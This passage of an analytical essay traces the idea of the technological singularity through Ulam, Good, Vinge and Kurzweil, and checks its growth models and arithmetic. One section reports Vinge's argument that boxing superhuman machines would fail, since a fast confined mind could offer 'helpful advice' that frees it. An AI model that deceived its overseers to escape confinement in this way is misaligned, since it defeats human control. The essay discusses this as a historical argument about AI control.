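# The singularity as a limit on foresight and as runaway growth: Vinge, Kurzweil and the prediction horizon

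## Where the word came from and what it has been used to mean

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a supposed point in the future after which machine intelligence or runaway technological growth makes human life radically different from anything before it. Two writers did most to spread the idea. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction author, tied it to the creation of minds greater than human. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, ties it to technological growth that keeps getting faster. Many people use the word to mean only a date after which nobody can say what will happen.

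Several of the authors below slide from one of these ideas to another within a page. The word makes this easier, because it came into writing about the future from mathematics and physics, where it already had two different meanings.

### Mathematics, growth and black holes

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a sensible answer. A simple example is 1/x. When x is 0.1 the formula gives 10, and when x is 0.001 it gives 1,000. When x is 0 it gives no answer, because division by zero has no meaning. A curve with a sharp corner is also singular at the corner, because it has no single slope there, even though nothing becomes infinite.

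Whether a growing quantity ever reaches such a point depends on how it grows. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years reaches 1,024 after a century. It becomes enormous but is still finite on any date, so an exponential curve has no singularity.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. Suppose a quantity takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The endless series of doublings takes twenty years in total. The formula 20/(20 − t), with t in years, behaves this way. It equals 1 at the start, 2 at year 10, 4 at year 15 and 8 at year 17.5, and at year 20 it is undefined because the denominator is zero. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

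Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, covers both kinds of growth with one equation, X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, and g is a constant. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and X reaches infinity at a fixed date. In one economic model that Sandberg reviews, a larger population has more ideas, and better technology feeds a larger population. Those two assumptions alone produce hyperbolic growth. The world's actual population left the hyperbolic path in the 1970s. Sandberg quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who remark that such singularities are idealisations, absent from reality, that foreshadow a change of regime. In such a change, some factor that the formula left out begins to determine growth.

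Physicists use the word in a related way. When a star has collapsed into a black hole, Einstein's general theory of relativity gives an infinite density at the centre, which they call a singularity. Most physicists take this to mean that the theory fails there and that a better one would give a different answer. The theory still holds at the event horizon, the surface around the centre from inside which no light can escape. If the black hole is large enough, an astronaut could fall through the horizon without noticing anything special, though people outside would lose sight of her for good.

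In physics, a singularity is a failure of a theory for anyone who uses it, while a horizon is a limit on what observers in a particular position can see. The same distinction applies to forecasting. Someone who cannot see past a certain date may have a model that fails there, or may be too far from that date.

### From Ulam to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe human history is one sentence in an obituary, *John von Neumann*, by Stanisław Ulam (1958). Von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, had died in February 1957. Ulam, his friend, recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

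Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence, although it gives little detail. Ulam does not make clear which of the two men chose the word. The sentence does not mention thinking machines, although von Neumann had worked for years on computers and automata, and the one just before it is about his worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics for a point near which a function comes close to every possible value without settling on any. Both men would have known that. Nothing in Ulam's text shows that he meant it as a metaphor for an unpredictable future, though it would make a good one. The sentence contains a claim about the pace of change and a claim that this pace cannot continue without a break in human affairs.

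Science-fiction writers had already drawn the same curve without using the word "singularity". Broderick (2012) points to a February 1952 essay by Robert Heinlein in *Galaxy* magazine that graphed what Heinlein called the curve of human achievement. The graph showed four guesses at the path after 1950. One soon went flat, one slowed, and two kept climbing. Heinlein thought that people relying on common sense stubbornly prefer the flat one.

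None of this explains why progress should run away. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied a mechanism in an essay that most authors date to 1965. The argument of Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes only a few lines, and it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
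2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer of machines than any human being.
4. Human designers made the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer should be able to make a better one.
5. The better machine is a better designer in its turn, and the process repeats. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and it leaves human intelligence far behind.

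Good does not spell out step 4, but the argument needs it. Step 5 is the weak one, because the earlier steps establish only one improvement, and an explosion needs the improvements to keep coming without dwindling. If one machine adds 10 points on some scale of ability, its successor 5, the next 2.5, and so on, the total gain never passes 20. The definition of ultraintelligence does not determine whether the improvements dwindle. It also includes no dates or speeds, so the explosion could in principle take an afternoon or a century.

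Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many writers who quote the passage, including Sandberg, leave out the proviso. Good did not call this a singularity, and his argument does not imply that nobody could foresee what comes afterwards.

Vinge brought together the word "singularity" and the idea of machine minds in a one-page opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he called the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Oliver Krüger (2021) reprints the key lines in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*. Vinge wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a transition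 "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He predicted that the world would then pass far beyond our understanding.

Krüger credits the 1983 article with the idea of an event horizon, but the lines he quotes don't mention one. They place Vinge's barrier at the centre of the black hole, where the theory fails, whereas the horizon that stops an outsider from seeing in is much further out. Perhaps this is only a loose image in a magazine column, but Vinge seems to have wanted both the failure of the theory and the limit on what can be seen. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, the slides for a lecture to programmers, Vinge (2005) gave two reasons for the name. He took from mathematics the idea of a place where the rules profoundly change, adding that nothing need become infinite there, and from physics the idea that what comes afterwards is harder to know.

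Vinge was not consistent about how much harder prediction becomes after the singularity. In an interview with *Wired* that Elon University dates to January 1995, he said that he used the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In a 2005 lecture, he said only that the sequel to the singularity would be "intrinsically less knowable" than the sequel to earlier advances. If the first claim is right, there is no point in trying to forecast what comes after the singularity, while the second allows for forecasts that are less reliable than usual.

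Kurzweil came to the term later than Vinge, through forecasts based on trends in computing, which he had been making since his first book in 1990. Krüger dates Kurzweil's use of "singularity" to his publications from 2005 on, the year *The Singularity Is Near* came out, but Kurzweil had already used the word in a 2001 essay on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. The book, several films and a business venture named Singularity University then brought the word to a much larger public than Vinge had reached.

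According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the function in Kurzweil's version of the singularity is the rate of progress, and Kurzweil holds that technological change is exponential. An exponential curve has no singular point, as the arithmetic above shows. Kurzweil's singularity is therefore a metaphor for growth so steep that it would look like a rupture to the people living through it. Sandberg complains that the name has led critics to assume that the whole idea depends on something going to infinity, and to dismiss it as unphysical.

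### Three attempts to sort the meanings

By the late 1990s, the word's meaning was confused enough that people began to list its different senses. In a 1998 comment on Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ideas: verticality, a time when technology develops extremely fast; superintelligence, the creation of artificial minds greater than human; and unpredictability, a time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom thought that Vinge believed in all three, but could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two happened and the future turned out to be fairly predictable, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed. Bostrom granted that this question is purely verbal, but he wanted it cleared up so that people would not talk past one another. He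 also doubted the unpredictability claim, and thought that making it part of the definition discouraged further thought.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on artificial intelligence, sorted arguments about the singularity into three schools. He identified a modest core claim and a stronger claim for each.

- Accelerating Change (Kurzweil). The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which one can say with fair precision when new technologies will arrive.
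- Event Horizon (Vinge). The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from the present. The strong claim is that only an equally smart mind could know what such minds would do, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable.
- Intelligence Explosion (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). The core claim is that smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

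The last school's strong claim fills the gap in Good's step 5 by stating the condition under which the gains do not dwindle, though it does not show that real machines would meet that condition. Yudkowsky thinks the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to contradict one another.

He also holds that Event Horizon is the original meaning because Vinge coined the word, but this is only partly right. Ulam had applied the word to accelerating technology 25 years earlier, and Vinge's 1983 passage mentions the creation of minds greater than ours before it mentions our failure to understand.

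Sandberg's list is the longest, with nine definitions:

- A. Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster.
- B. Self-improving technology: better tools speed up the making of better tools.
- C. Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop.
- D. Emergence of superintelligence.
- E. Prediction horizon: rapid change, or superhuman intelligence, makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge.
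- F. Phase transition: the world shifts to a new form of organisation.
- G. Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until there is a crisis.
- H. Inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and starts to slow down.
- I. Infinite progress: the rate of progress somewhere becomes infinite in finite time. Few people, if any, think this plausible, Sandberg notes.

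Some entries are less useful than others. Yudkowsky had already objected that the inflexion point is a definition and not a thesis, because it picks out a moment without giving a reason to care about it. But such a detailed list lets readers check which meanings imply others, and some that look inseparable are not. Sandberg gives a case of superintelligence without acceleration, a simple formal version of a sketch by Yudkowsky. In it, human intelligence stays at 100 on some scale, while machines start at 10 and gain one point a year. Machines overtake people after ninety years, though progress has not sped up. People might well experience this as a sudden leap, since they pay little attention to differences between machines far below their own level. Acceleration without superintelligence is also conceivable. Vinge, in the 1993 essay that made the word famous, wrote that fast progress without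 superhuman minds would bring only "a glut of technical riches".

Definitions A and E matter most to forecasters, because A describes a curve that one might extend and E describes the point at which extending it stops being useful. The other definitions all describe something that happens in the world, whereas E describes a prediction horizon, the point beyond which a given forecaster's predictions are no better than ignorance. Its position depends on who is forecasting and what they know, much as the horizon of a black hole matters only to those outside it. Sandberg's wording also allows the prediction horizon two separate causes, rapid change and superhuman intelligence, either of which might occur without the other. The definitions therefore leave open whether the singularity is a cause, a rate of change, or a limit on what we can know.

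## Vinge's account: minds greater than human

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, traces everything to one event, the creation of minds greater than human. Faster progress and failed predictions both follow from it. He wrote the essay for a NASA symposium, in a chatty style, and never set out his argument in steps. In order, the steps are roughly these:

1. Within about thirty years, people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, by at least one of four routes.
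2. Once superhuman minds do the inventing, progress will be much faster.
3. Those minds can also create still more intelligent minds, and in less time.
4. The resulting change will be as great as the rise of human beings among the animals.
5. Our models of the world come from before that change, so we will have to discard them.

### Four routes and one analogy

The first of the four routes is a computer that "wakes up" with more than human intelligence. Second, a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. Third, links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Fourth, biologists might improve the human brain directly.

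Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. Having several routes helps only if they can fail separately. If four independent routes each had a one-in-four chance of success, there would be about a 68% chance that at least one would succeed. But Vinge thought the first three depended largely on better hardware, and in notes he added to *Technological Singularity* in 2003, he said the biological route does too, indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four might fail together.

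Vinge thought there was an easier route than building a mind from nothing. He called it intelligence amplification, and it includes networks and interfaces. It starts from people, in whom evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He thought that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. On this route, some of the superhuman minds would be former human beings, which makes it less clear who would no longer be able to foresee the future.

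Vinge supports step 2 with an analogy. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Selection tests a design by whether creatures live or die with it, so the world has to act as its own simulator. People can run simulations in their heads, such as imagining whether a bridge would fall before building it, and Vinge thinks this lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. Machines would run such simulations much faster still, and he concludes that this would separate us from our past as sharply as we are separated from the lower animals.

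The two halves of the analogy don't quite match. Human beings sped up nature's trials and also moved them into the mind, where a failed idea does almost no harm. A faster simulator only speeds up something people already do. It might still change the world enormously, but the analogy doesn't show that the change would be of the same kind.

Vinge gives even less support for step 3. He writes that there "seems no reason why" progress would not include making still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter timescale. This is Good's intelligence explosion, and like Good, Vinge doesn't rule out that the gains will dwindle. Vinge calls the result "an exponential runaway", but he uses the phrase loosely, and his argument doesn't depend on any particular formula for growth.

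For step 5, Vinge mostly argues from the size of the change. When he asks what would happen a month or two after the singularity, or a day or two, he answers that he has only analogies, and he offers the rise of humankind. In the original paper, he writes that "our models must be discarded". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the slightly revised version in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, has "our old models". The added "old" makes it easier to see that people may be able to build new models after discarding the old ones. Vinge doesn't argue in either version that they could not.

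### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge draws the essay's most useful distinction in passing, while arguing about safety. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought this would never work. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for you would be about half a minute for them. Over several of your years, he argues, you would surely think of some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

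Vinge calls this kind of advantage weak superhumanity, meaning a human-like mind that runs faster. Strong superhumanity requires a qualitatively higher kind of mind. To show the difference, he imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed. The dog would have the same kinds of thoughts sooner, but Vinge doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to a single human insight.

In the original paper, Vinge adds in brackets that the result might be different if someone first rewired the dog's mind cleverly and then ran it fast. The *Whole Earth Review* text leaves this out, which is a pity, because it suggests how one kind of superhumanity might lead to the other. Unlike a dog, a fast human-like mind could study its own brain and spend thousands of subjective years redesigning itself. If time and effort are enough, weak superhumanity might turn into strong superhumanity quite quickly,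 as measured from outside. Speed won't help if the redesign needs an idea that no human-like mind can have.

Vinge thought that a weakly superhuman mind would probably "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. He doesn't explain why there, but to a mind running a million times faster than a human one, three weeks would feel like more than 50,000 years. Later in the essay he argues that a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, because within a few thousand years it would only repeat itself, like a tape loop.

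The argument needs both weakly and strongly superhuman minds, at different steps. A weakly superhuman mind is enough for step 2, because it runs simulations faster. But it gives little support to step 5. People would struggle to keep up with such a mind, but its motives and methods might be quite familiar, like those of a very productive colleague. The claim that our models fail depends on strong superhumanity, for which Vinge offers little support beyond the dog thought experiment. That experiment makes it believable that some minds are of a higher kind than others, but it doesn't establish that any kind exists as far above ours as ours is above a dog's.

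Vinge noticed that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and he thought that our "best guesses" about life after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. He then made several tentative predictions of his own, which take up a good part of the essay. Strongly superhuman minds would communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far higher than speech allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem. There would still be plenty of niches for automation of about human ability. Traditional ideas of good and evil would no longer fit, because they assume isolated minds with narrow channels between them, though he believed that some notions of ethics would still apply.

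### The essence of the singularity and the opaque wall

Vinge knew Ulam's sentence about von Neumann and thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary progress. But Vinge wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches, alluding to Gunther Stent, a biologist who had predicted in 1969 that progress would end in a golden age. Stent himself had named transhuman intelligence as one thing that would upset his forecast. In Vinge's view, technology could advance very fast without superhuman intelligence and still lead only to a comfortable plateau.

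He uses the word "essence" again for the "intellectual runaway" that would never come if machines failed to wake up. This fits well enough with the earlier remark if greater minds arrive first and then produce the runaway. He doesn't count rising computer speed as the singularity in either place.

For Vinge, the singularity is the arrival of superhuman minds, with its consequences. He brings in the failure of our models to explain why "singularity" is a fair name for that event. This partly answers Bostrom's question of whether there would have been a singularity if superhuman minds arrived and the future stayed fairly predictable. Going by the essay's wording, there would have been one, but Vinge would have given it a misleading name.

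The essay's best-known image of ignorance is the "opaque wall across the future", which Vinge says writers of "hard" science fiction felt. These writers try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. They had once been able to set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they found that careful extrapolation led to the unknowable in the near future. Vinge was one of these writers and plainly shared the feeling. In his 1983 *Omni* piece, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he wrote in his own voice that the singularity makes it impossible to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. Still, the difficulty was in extending present trends far enough to furnish a plausible story, and writers found ways round it. By 2003 Vinge was describing a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible or for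 keeping them away from the plot. In 2005 he estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventures had posthuman or transhuman characters somewhere in the background.

The phrase "event horizon", which many people now connect with Vinge, came from others and does not appear in the body of his 1993 essay. The guest editor who asked him for the magazine version used it as a metaphor in a headnote to Vinge's *Technological Singularity*. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, explained the physics of black holes, including the event horizon, before crediting Vinge with applying the metaphor to human events.

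### "Completely unknowable"

Critics often quote Vinge as saying that things are "completely unknowable" after the singularity. He said this in the *Wired* interview with the magazine's executive editor, *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995). Kelly had defined a singularity as the point where a mathematical function goes infinite, and asked what that meant for culture. Vinge replied that his vision was "very narrow". He said that if people ever make machines as smart as themselves, it is a small leap to smarter machines, and that is the end of the human era. He added that this is called a singularity because things are completely unknowable beyond it.

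This claim is much stronger than the essay's. Nobody can replace a model of something completely unknowable, and "completely" rules out even the best guesses that Vinge had published two years earlier. As in the essay, though, he chose the name because of ignorance, and he is naming the arrival of smarter machines.

Elsewhere in the interview, Vinge said he leaned increasingly towards the view that we see no other intelligent life in the universe because advanced civilisations are so weird that there is no way to interact with them. This fits the strong claim. But his answer to another question suggests otherwise. When Kelly offered him an imaginary return ticket through time, he chose to go fifty years ahead, by which time the singularity would have happened if he was right about it. He expected to gain good, perhaps even profitable, information whether or not it had happened, whereas a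 traveller to a completely unknowable world would not expect to bring much back. The question was lighthearted, however, so his answer is only weak evidence.

### The 1998 restatement

In September 1998 the members of the Extropians email list, many of them enthusiasts for radical technology, spent two weeks arguing about Vinge's idea. Robin Hanson, an economist, wanted to hold the discussion to what Vinge himself had claimed, and forwarded his replies to the list. A selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) includes two of them. In the earlier one, Vinge reduced his position to two claims:

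1. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for a while.
2. Its existence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

The second claim is a comparison, and it is much weaker than "completely unknowable". Jet engines are less understandable than windmills, but people still understand a lot about jet engines. The word "qualitatively" makes the claim somewhat stronger, since it suggests a difference that extra study would not remove, but Vinge didn't say how large the difference would be. He added that his two claims left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. He liked to speculate about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so, and he considered some scenarios more likely than others, which someone wholly ignorant of that world would have no grounds to do.

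For planning, he divided the future into three cases. There might be no singularity, or none that anyone could recognise. There might be a hard takeoff, in which the change is sudden, or a soft takeoff, in which it is gradual. He then said how he would bet, while calling it foolish to do so, and ranked the likelihoods as follows:

- Most likely was a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained distribution", meaning huge numbers of small computers working together.
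- Next came no singularity at all, because people never get beyond software engineering as we know it and fail to manage complexity.
- Two possibilities tied for third place. One was intelligence amplification. The other was "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's idea that humanity and its technology are merging into a single superorganism, which Vinge expected to be a very gentle takeoff.

The ranking covers how the singularity might arrive, not what comes after it. It also shows that Vinge did not define the singularity by its speed. He ranked a very hard takeoff first but still included one so gentle that an audience member at a 1982 conference on artificial intelligence said it had already happened centuries ago.

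An exasperated Hanson wrote that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes will come when we get superhumans, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about dates and speeds were undefended and not part of the concept. He was right about those opinions, but his summary leaves out Vinge's second claim, which is about both how big the changes will be and how well anyone will understand them.

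Another member, Michael Lorrey, objected that the singularity is really a horizon. As people become more intelligent, they also see further, so the incomprehensible part of the future keeps receding and nobody ever reaches it. He thought that, to some people alive today, Internet users are already beyond it. In forecasting terms, Lorrey was saying that everyone has a prediction horizon and that enhancement moves it further into the future.

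Vinge conceded much of this. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon, and he liked that the word implied continuing change. He still preferred "singularity", for two reasons.

His first reason was the size of the change. The word "horizon" reminded him of earlier technological horizons, which the human mind had been flexible enough to accommodate. He expected this change to be more like the difference between a human being and a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, though enhanced people might cope with it easily.

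The other reason was personal identity. A horizon recedes from a traveller who stays the same person, and Vinge doubted that anyone would. A four-cell embryo becomes a child, who could be called an enhanced embryo, but the change is so great that nobody would say the embryo had travelled towards its horizon. He had given Kelly a similar picture, in which a person is a thimble of indigo dye poured first into a bath, then into a swimming pool and finally into the Atlantic. If he is right, enhancement does little for a forecaster who hopes to see past the singularity, because whoever sees past it will be somebody else. This argument has no bearing on whether the enhanced mind's forecasts are any good.

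### If there is no singularity

Vinge never treated the singularity as certain, and he became more specific about what might prevent it. In 1993 he worried that the brain might have far more computing power than most people supposed. Ten years later he wrote that he had missed the strongest counter-argument, which was about software. People might build computers with enough raw power but never learn to organise the parts into anything superhuman. He summed this up in a half-joking law that the most a software system can achieve is proportional to the logarithm of its hardware's power. If so, hardware a million times better than some starting point would support software only twice as effective as hardware a thousand times better. Even if hardware improved exponentially, software would improve only linearly, and there would be no runaway growth.

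Vinge (2007) explored a future without a singularity in a talk to the Long Now Foundation, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which ever larger software projects collapse. Demand for better chips then disappears, and hardware stops improving even where physics would allow more progress. In this scenario, nerds in old people's homes are asking by 2040 where the singularity is. For the longer run, he sketched scenarios of a return to nuclear confrontation, a golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He feared that the wheel was much more plausible than the golden age.

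Vinge gave this talk as an exercise, and he still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. He had said the same in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), but added that it was "not at all a sure thing" and might itself be catastrophic. He thought much depended on how fast it happened. He defined a hard takeoff as one that took perhaps less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning, and compared it to an avalanche that nobody could plan for. He saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff, which would last years. In 2003 he had given different durations, with a hard takeoff taking a few hundred hours and a soft one taking decades or more than a century. In an interview with Wired (2012), he said that avoiding existential threats was at the top of his list.

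### How far Vinge held the view credited to him

People usually credit Vinge with the view that nothing can be predicted past the singularity, and he said so more than once. Soon after he retired from teaching, he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". In the 2007 talk, he said that events after it are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, a comparison he also made in speaking to the magazine Reason. He concluded from this that, almost by definition, long-term thinking makes little sense in a future with a singularity.

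Vinge's flat statement of 1995 comes between two more careful ones, in 1993 and 1998, so he didn't begin with the strong claim and gradually give it up. In the 2005 talks he said only "less knowable", and the flatworm comparison came later. He tended to state the idea flatly when he was introducing it in a sentence or two, and he was most careful in 1998, when critics were asking exactly what he meant. The 1998 wording is therefore the better guide to what he would have defended.

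Vinge's own advice and predictions also fit the weaker claim. The 1993 essay advises that we are free to set the singularity's initial conditions and so make the outcome less hostile, which is useful advice only if we can foresee some consequences of our choices. In the flatworm talk, Vinge also said that space settlements would probably be important after a singularity, though surrounded by things we cannot conceive. He seems to have believed that people who remain as they are would understand the posthuman world much less well than they have understood any earlier change, but that a few of its features could still be guessed. This limit applies to unenhanced observers and results from superhuman minds, which remain the core of his account.

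This limit gives no reason to distrust forecasts about the years before such minds exist, but Vinge had other reasons to distrust them. In 2005 he told an audience of programmers not to accept a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and recommended working out several credible scenarios and watching for signs of each. He had largely based his own window for the singularity, 2005 to 2030, on extrapolating the trend in computer hardware.

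## Kurzweil's account: accelerating growth

Kurzweil bases almost everything he says about the singularity on extending curves, the kind of extrapolation that Vinge warned programmers against. In his account, progress has been speeding up since the first living cells. Machines more intelligent than people arrive late in this history, and they matter mainly because they keep progress accelerating after it becomes too fast for human brains.

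### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, sets out the law as a series of observations about evolutionary processes, among which he counts technology. They amount to four steps:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, and the next stage works with them. Once evolution had DNA, for example, it could run faster experiments. Engineers use this year's computers to design next year's.
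2. Progress therefore speeds up exponentially, and so do its "returns", such as speed and cost-effectiveness.
3. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it. This adds a second level of exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows.
4. Any particular method, or paradigm, eventually exhausts its potential. A new one then replaces it, and exponential growth continues.

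Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. In Sandberg's equation X′ = gX^φ, knowledge helps produce more knowledge whenever φ is above zero, but growth is exponential only when φ equals 1. If φ is one half, knowledge grows roughly as the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Kurzweil therefore needs evidence of how much each stage helps the next. He says the law holds for all technology but that he can measure it precisely only in information technology, and his main evidence is the history of computing.

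Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. On his logarithmic scale, exponential growth would make a straight line, but the points curved upwards. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The machines belonged to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits.

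Each paradigm follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a period of rapid growth and a levelling off. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to level off by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and expected three-dimensional circuits to take over. Critics of exponential forecasts often cite rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food and space. He replies that technology's resources are not fixed in this way, because it draws on the tools it has already produced, which keep improving, and on human ingenuity in changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy limit computation in the end, but thinks these limits will not matter before the twenty-second century.

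Step 4 has the weakest support. It relies on only four past handovers between paradigms, and in each case a replacement happened to be within reach. Kurzweil did name candidates for the next one, including nanotubes and optical computing. But a chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if every new paradigm arrives on time and grows at least as fast as the last. Demand for faster computers may fund the search for a new paradigm, but it can't guarantee that a suitable one exists.

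### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. A simple sum then reproduces his number. Let the first decade run at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times that rate, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth:

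10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

His other figures fit the same steps. He says a century's worth of progress will take 25 calendar years, and the steps give 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the first half of the third. Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of one of his talks, gives 10,000 years of change in the next ninety years and 20,000 in the next hundred, while the steps give 10,220 and 20,460. In the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, online as The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), he says the twentieth century was worth about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000. The total is 19.98 years if the 1990s ran at that rate, the 1980s at half of it, and so on back.

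The trouble with the steps is that they credit each decade with the speed it reaches only at its end. A rate that doubles smoothly starts the century at 1 and gets to 2 after ten years. The continuous sum is

(10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

and a century's worth of progress takes about thirty years instead of 25. For a claim this rough, the difference hardly matters. With either method, the twenty-first century brings 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth.

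A year of progress is harder to define. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* points out that doubling every ten years means growing 7% a year, and that in a doubling series the last term matches the sum of all the earlier ones. The decade from 1992 to 2002 would then have brought as much progress as the million years before it. Kurzweil could answer that doublings used to take longer, which would give the distant past a larger share. He can't say this about the twentieth century, however, because his figure of twenty years depends on ten-year doublings throughout. On those numbers, the 1990s alone match the previous ninety years, which included antibiotics, nuclear power and the transistor. That is a strange claim about technology as a whole, though it may be true of computing.

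In the 2005 chapter, Kurzweil also says that the next twenty years' worth of progress will take fourteen years, and the same amount again only seven. The critic in *Appendix L*, an online discussion of Kurzweil, keeps halving the time and, after fifteen rounds, gets a doubling in roughly eight hours, about 27 years in the future. If the halving never stopped, growth would be hyperbolic and reach infinity after 28 years. Kurzweil doesn't assume this, though his choice of fourteen and seven makes it easy to think he does. If the rate of progress doubles each decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The blocks keep shrinking, but more and more slowly, and their total length has no limit.

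The 20,000-year figure also assumes ordinary exponential growth, without the intelligence explosion Kurzweil describes. He imagines a thousand scientists who are each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and think a thousand times faster, so that a year is like a millennium to them. They would use that time to make themselves more intelligent still. Once they were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, he says, they would produce a century of progress in an hour. That is nearly 900,000 times today's rate. With a doubling every ten years, the rate would be only 1,024 times today's by 2100 and would take almost another century to reach that level. Kurzweil does say that the doublings themselves will come faster, but the 20,000-year figure doesn't include this.

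### Growth that stays finite and growth that does not

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, puts the law into equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. More knowledge makes computers more powerful, and more powerful computers add to knowledge faster. If both effects are proportional, then W′ = cW, where W′ is the rate at which knowledge grows and c is a constant, so knowledge grows exponentially.

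To include the growing resources of step 3, Kurzweil multiplies by N, the amount that people spend on computing, and lets N grow exponentially at a rate k:

W′ = cNW, with N = N₀e^(kt)

The growth rate of knowledge, W′/W, is now cN, which itself grows exponentially. Adding it up from time zero gives

W = W₀ exp[(cN₀/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

This is double exponential growth, which soon becomes extremely fast but is finite at every date. The 2001 essay gave a different formula, which simplifies to exp(Ct²). Its exponent grows only as the square of time, so it isn't a double exponential, although Kurzweil called it one and Sandberg's review repeated the error. The 2005 derivation corrects it.

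Sandberg has a deeper objection. In Kurzweil's equations, spending on computers follows a fixed schedule whatever happens to knowledge. Yet better technology should make the economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on computers. Suppose that spending rises with some small power of knowledge, W^ε. Then

W′ = cW^(1+ε)

and the solution becomes infinite at

T = 1/(cεW₀^ε)

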